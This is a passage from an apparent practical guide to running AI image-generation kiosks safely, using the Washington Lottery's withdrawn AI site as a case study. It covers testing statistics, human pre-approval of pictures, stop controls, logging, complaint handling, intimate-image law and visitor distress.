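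The evidence for the topless picture is her account and the copy she gave to KTTH, a Seattle radio station. The station could not authenticate it, according to MyNorthwest's *Washington's Lottery forced to pull site after creating AI porn* (2024). The lottery confirmed that it had received a report of such a picture, but said it had not seen the picture. It also confirmed that it had agreed rules with the developers before the launch, including one that people be fully clothed, and that it closed the site on 2 April. In a statement to Fox News, it said the site had made thousands of images "that all fall within the prescribed guidelines". It did not say how it knew this, and unless somebody had looked at all the images, it knew only that nobody else had complained.

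Ars Technica's *After AI-generated porn report, Washington Lottery pulls down interactive web app* (2024) reports that the lottery did not answer questions about the model, the suppliers or the specific safeguards. A few weeks earlier, LBBOnline's *Test a Win with Washington Lottery's Department of Imagination* (2024), an article in the advertising trade press, had named the suppliers as the agency VML Seattle and the AI studio Secret Level. Secret Level's platform extracted personal traits from each selfie and added them to the prompt. Neither company named the underlying model or described what enforced the clothing rule.

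The cause is unknown. One of the traits might have been associated with nudity, as "japanese body" was in early Stable Diffusion, or the swimming theme might have led to bare skin. The lottery had the developers check the settings and was comfortable with them, so there may have been no obvious mistake to correct.

VML Seattle had tested the system, and its creative director described a lot of "testing, trial and error" to get pictures that were on brand and shareable. But a test can easily miss a fault this rare. If 1 picture in 5,000 was topless, there was a 55% chance that a test of 3,000 pictures would have produced no topless pictures.

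### How many test pictures are enough

If none of the *n* pictures in a test are bad, the true rate of bad pictures could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If a share *p* of all pictures is bad, the chance that *n* test pictures are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher.

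The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) made the same point, noting that after no events among *n* patients, three events among another *n* would be quite possible.

Suppose an operator tests an installation with 60 artworks, like Artworks Reimagined, by making 50 pictures from each with different seeds. All 3,000 are clean. The overall rate could still be 0.1%, and at that rate an event producing 172 pictures, as Artworks Reimagined did, would have a 16% chance of showing at least one bad one. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes:

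| Clean test pictures | Highest plausible rate | Chance of a bad picture in the next 172 | Chance of a bad picture in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 1.7% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 40% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 16% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 10% |

These figures are pessimistic, because the true rate may be far below the limit. To keep the chance of any bad picture at 5% or less, even at the highest plausible rate, an operator needs about 60 clean test pictures for every picture the installation will show. That is feasible for a six-hour event, but a screen that shows 1,000 pictures a day for a month would need 1.8 million test pictures.

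The limit for a single artwork is much weaker. Fifty clean pictures only show that the artwork's rate of bad pictures is probably below 6%. If one artwork had a rate of 6% and the other 59 had a rate of zero, the average would be exactly 0.1%, so the overall result can hide one quite risky artwork. Visitors also don't choose artworks evenly. If a fifth of them picked that artwork, an event with 172 pictures would have an 88% chance of showing at least one bad picture.

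Testing every artwork to the 0.1% standard would take 3,000 pictures each, or 180,000 in total. At GenFrame's speed of 15 seconds per picture, one computer would need a month. A faster approach is to focus testing where problems are likely, using more seeds for popular artworks and those with people in them than for landscapes. If the software logs what the output filter blocks during the test, staff can also identify the artworks that repeatedly trigger the filter and drop them.

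The calculation assumes that the test resembles real use. Several things can break that assumption:

- **Inputs.** Staff who pose politely for the test will not cover what visitors do. In Artworks Reimagined, one group posed with one person on another's shoulders and a third hanging between two others, and the model failed to reproduce the pose. Testers should include people who have permission to misbehave.
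- **Reviewers.** If the people checking the test pictures miss one bad picture in five, the limit after 3,000 clean pictures rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. They may miss far more of some kinds, such as religious insults they don't recognise.
- **Changes.** A new model version, negative prompt or guidance scale makes a different system, and the old test no longer counts. If a test finds a bad picture and the operator rewrites the negative prompt, the count starts again from zero.

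### Checking every picture in advance

Sampling is unnecessary if the installation can show only pictures that staff have already seen. The 3,000 test pictures in the example could serve as the stock. Each visitor would choose an artwork and receive one of its 50 pictures, and no picture would repeat until a 51st visitor chose the same artwork. At three seconds a picture, one person could check the whole stock in two and a half hours, and a second person could then repeat the check.

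Staff should store the approved image files as well as the seeds, because a software update or a different graphics card can change the picture a seed produces.

Visitors' poses make this harder because no two are identical. An operator could prepare ten poses for each of the 60 artworks, with five seeds each, which again makes 3,000 pictures. The installation would match each visitor's pose to the nearest prepared one. Groups would need their own set of poses. Like any fixed choice of poses, this would keep out salutes but make the installation somewhat less fun.

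Something similar might have worked for the lottery. Its holidays came from a fixed list, so staff could have approved a few dozen clothed figures for each holiday and had software insert only the visitor's face. The results would probably have been less personal than those from Secret Level, which used the visitor's traits to build the whole picture, but staff would have settled the clothing before the launch.

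### Approving new pictures before they appear

When the pictures have to be new, a staff member can approve each one before it reaches the public screen. This is practical only at moderate speeds, so it does not suit installations like Shadowplay. Artworks Reimagined produced a picture about every two minutes, which leaves plenty of time. If a screen shows 1,000 pictures in an eight-hour day, the staff member has to make a decision every 29 seconds.

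Approval makes visitors wait. In *I Can Wait a Minute*, Greis, Alt and colleagues (2014) studied how long people will tolerate delays on public displays. They first surveyed people online, mostly students, and analysed answers from 101 who had never posted to a public display. Of these, 83% agreed that such displays need moderation, but 81% expected their own message to appear instantly. Without moderation, 48% would accept a delay of at most one minute, but about 55% said they would accept an hour or more if messages were moderated.

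Their behaviour test had a less favourable result. For two months in 2013, the researchers let people send messages and photos through Twitter to five screens on a university campus. The software delayed posts by 0, 30 or 90 seconds, changing the delay every two hours without telling users. The researchers chose 30 seconds as the time a dedicated moderator would need and 90 seconds as the time paid online reviewers would need.

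| Delay | Posts | Compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | – |
| 30 seconds | 127 | 15% fewer |
| 90 seconds | 72 | 52% fewer |

The delay had no significant effect on whether people posted again. Some users with a 90-second wait were unsure whether the display was working and discussed whether somebody was checking the posts.

Kiosk visitors would probably tolerate a moderation delay better than the users in this experiment did. They already expect to wait while the model works, and they are standing at the kiosk, whereas many of the campus users posted from elsewhere. The operator can also tell them about the moderation, and Greis and colleagues conclude that people accept longer delays when they know about it. A line such as "A member of our team checks every picture" should therefore be on the screen from the start. Greis and colleagues recommend automatic checks or moderation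 after posting for displays meant to attract as many posts as possible. In a hall full of children, however, a human check is worth losing 15% of the pictures.

Giving visitors something to do also makes a wait easier. In Artworks Reimagined, research assistants interviewed participants before showing them the result, and only three participants commented on the waiting time. Outside a study, a short conversation about the chosen artwork could serve the same purpose. A moving graphic on the waiting screen may also help. Stanford University (2025) reports that, in experiments, moderate-speed animations made people more willing to wait than slow, fast or no animation, although those experiments concerned online waits.

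The person approving pictures needs a separate screen that faces away from the public. It could show how many new pictures have arrived, as a red square did for the assistant in Oppenlaender and colleagues' viewing software. It could also show each picture as a thumbnail, to reveal any message hidden in an illusion. A picture should stay hidden unless the reviewer approves it.

A reviewer who has approved 400 harmless pictures in a row may get bored and approve the next one without looking. Shorter shifts help, and the software can occasionally insert a known bad picture to check whether the reviewer rejects it. The software must be unable to show that picture on the public screen, even if the reviewer approves it.

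### Stopping, logging and handling complaints

Every installation needs a stop control that any member of staff can use without asking permission. Pressing it should replace the current picture with an approved one and hold back all images in the queue or on their way to an online gallery. A physical switch that changes the video source is safer than a button in the image software, because it still works when that software freezes. Staff should test the stop control each morning before opening.

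The lottery heard about the picture early in the week and had the developers check the settings. It closed the site only after further internal discussion, about three hours after KTTH's inquiry. An operator should turn the installation off first and then investigate.

A log lets staff find out what happened. For each picture, it should record the time, the complete prompt and negative prompt, the seed, the model version, the filter's scores and whether the picture reached the screen. Staff can then usually reproduce the picture and test a fix. The lottery said it had never seen the picture, so if it kept such a log, it apparently didn't use it to find the picture.

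Logs can also harm visitors, especially when they contain photos of them. Artworks Reimagined stored no photos and, before visitors began, showed them a consent screen describing the data it collected. If a picture resembles the visitor, only a few named people should have access to the log, and the software should delete entries after a fixed period.

The woman in Washington told a friend who happened to know someone at the lottery. A better route for complaints is a phone number or web form, shown beside the screen and on every picture visitors take home. Each visitor to Artworks Reimagined received a short code that linked their interview to their picture. Complaints could use a similar code, so that staff could find the picture without asking someone to email a topless image of herself. The plan should also name the person who decides whether to reopen.

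An explicit or hateful image that gets past the filters is harder to withdraw once a visitor has taken it home. Many participants in Artworks Reimagined wanted to download their pictures, and the researchers recommend offering a QR code or a print. Staff should approve each picture before it is made available for download, printed or added to an online gallery.

Operators who use visitors' photos or publish a gallery may also have legal duties. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires certain platforms to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this requirement since 19 May 2026. According to FTC guidance, a covered platform must remove a picture and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, and penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. Covered platforms include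 websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, so an online gallery of visitors' pictures might qualify, while a screen with no website probably would not. The Act extends to nonprofit organisations, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, so a museum's charitable status does not exempt it. State law can also apply. In Washington, disclosing an intimate image without the subject's consent is illegal even if the image is fabricated, according to the state Attorney General's Office. Other countries have their own rules on intimate images and on storing photos of identifiable people, so an operator should take local legal advice before collecting photos.

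### Distress at harmless pictures

A picture can upset a visitor without containing anything explicit or hateful. Two young children cried at Artworks Reimagined because they had expected to see themselves in the pictures. According to Oppenlaender and colleagues, this happened even with abstract source artworks, such as those of Jean-Michel Basquiat, where an adult would hardly expect a likeness. The researchers interviewed only adults and don't report how many children took part, so the share of children who were upset is unknown.

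Adults were sometimes disappointed too. Of the 79 people interviewed, 54 found some mismatch between what they expected and what they got, though most still enjoyed themselves. One found the result "sad and gloomy". Another said of a group picture that "it was supposed to be funny, and this is more grim". The skeletons did not capture facial expressions, so a laughing visitor could appear solemn in the image, with spaghetti-like fingers.

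No filter for nudity, gore or hate would have blocked these pictures, even with a stricter threshold. Visitors' expectations matter more. Oppenlaender and colleagues advise against calling an installation a "camera booth" if it cannot reproduce a likeness, and suggest letting visitors set the mood of the picture. Staff can also show a child earlier results before the countdown begins and explain that the person in the picture will be somebody else. A private preview would let a parent decide whether the result should go on the big screen.

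A picture can also hurt someone by improving on their appearance. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that AI editing smoothed away the signs of Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition in a workplace photo. Tests by BBC Wales found that several AI tools removed visible differences from people's pictures. An explicit-content filter would pass such a picture, and a staff member who had not seen the visitor would probably approve it. Trial sessions before opening should therefore include children with their parents and people with scars, skin conditions or missing limbs, and the operator should ask them how they feel about their pictures.
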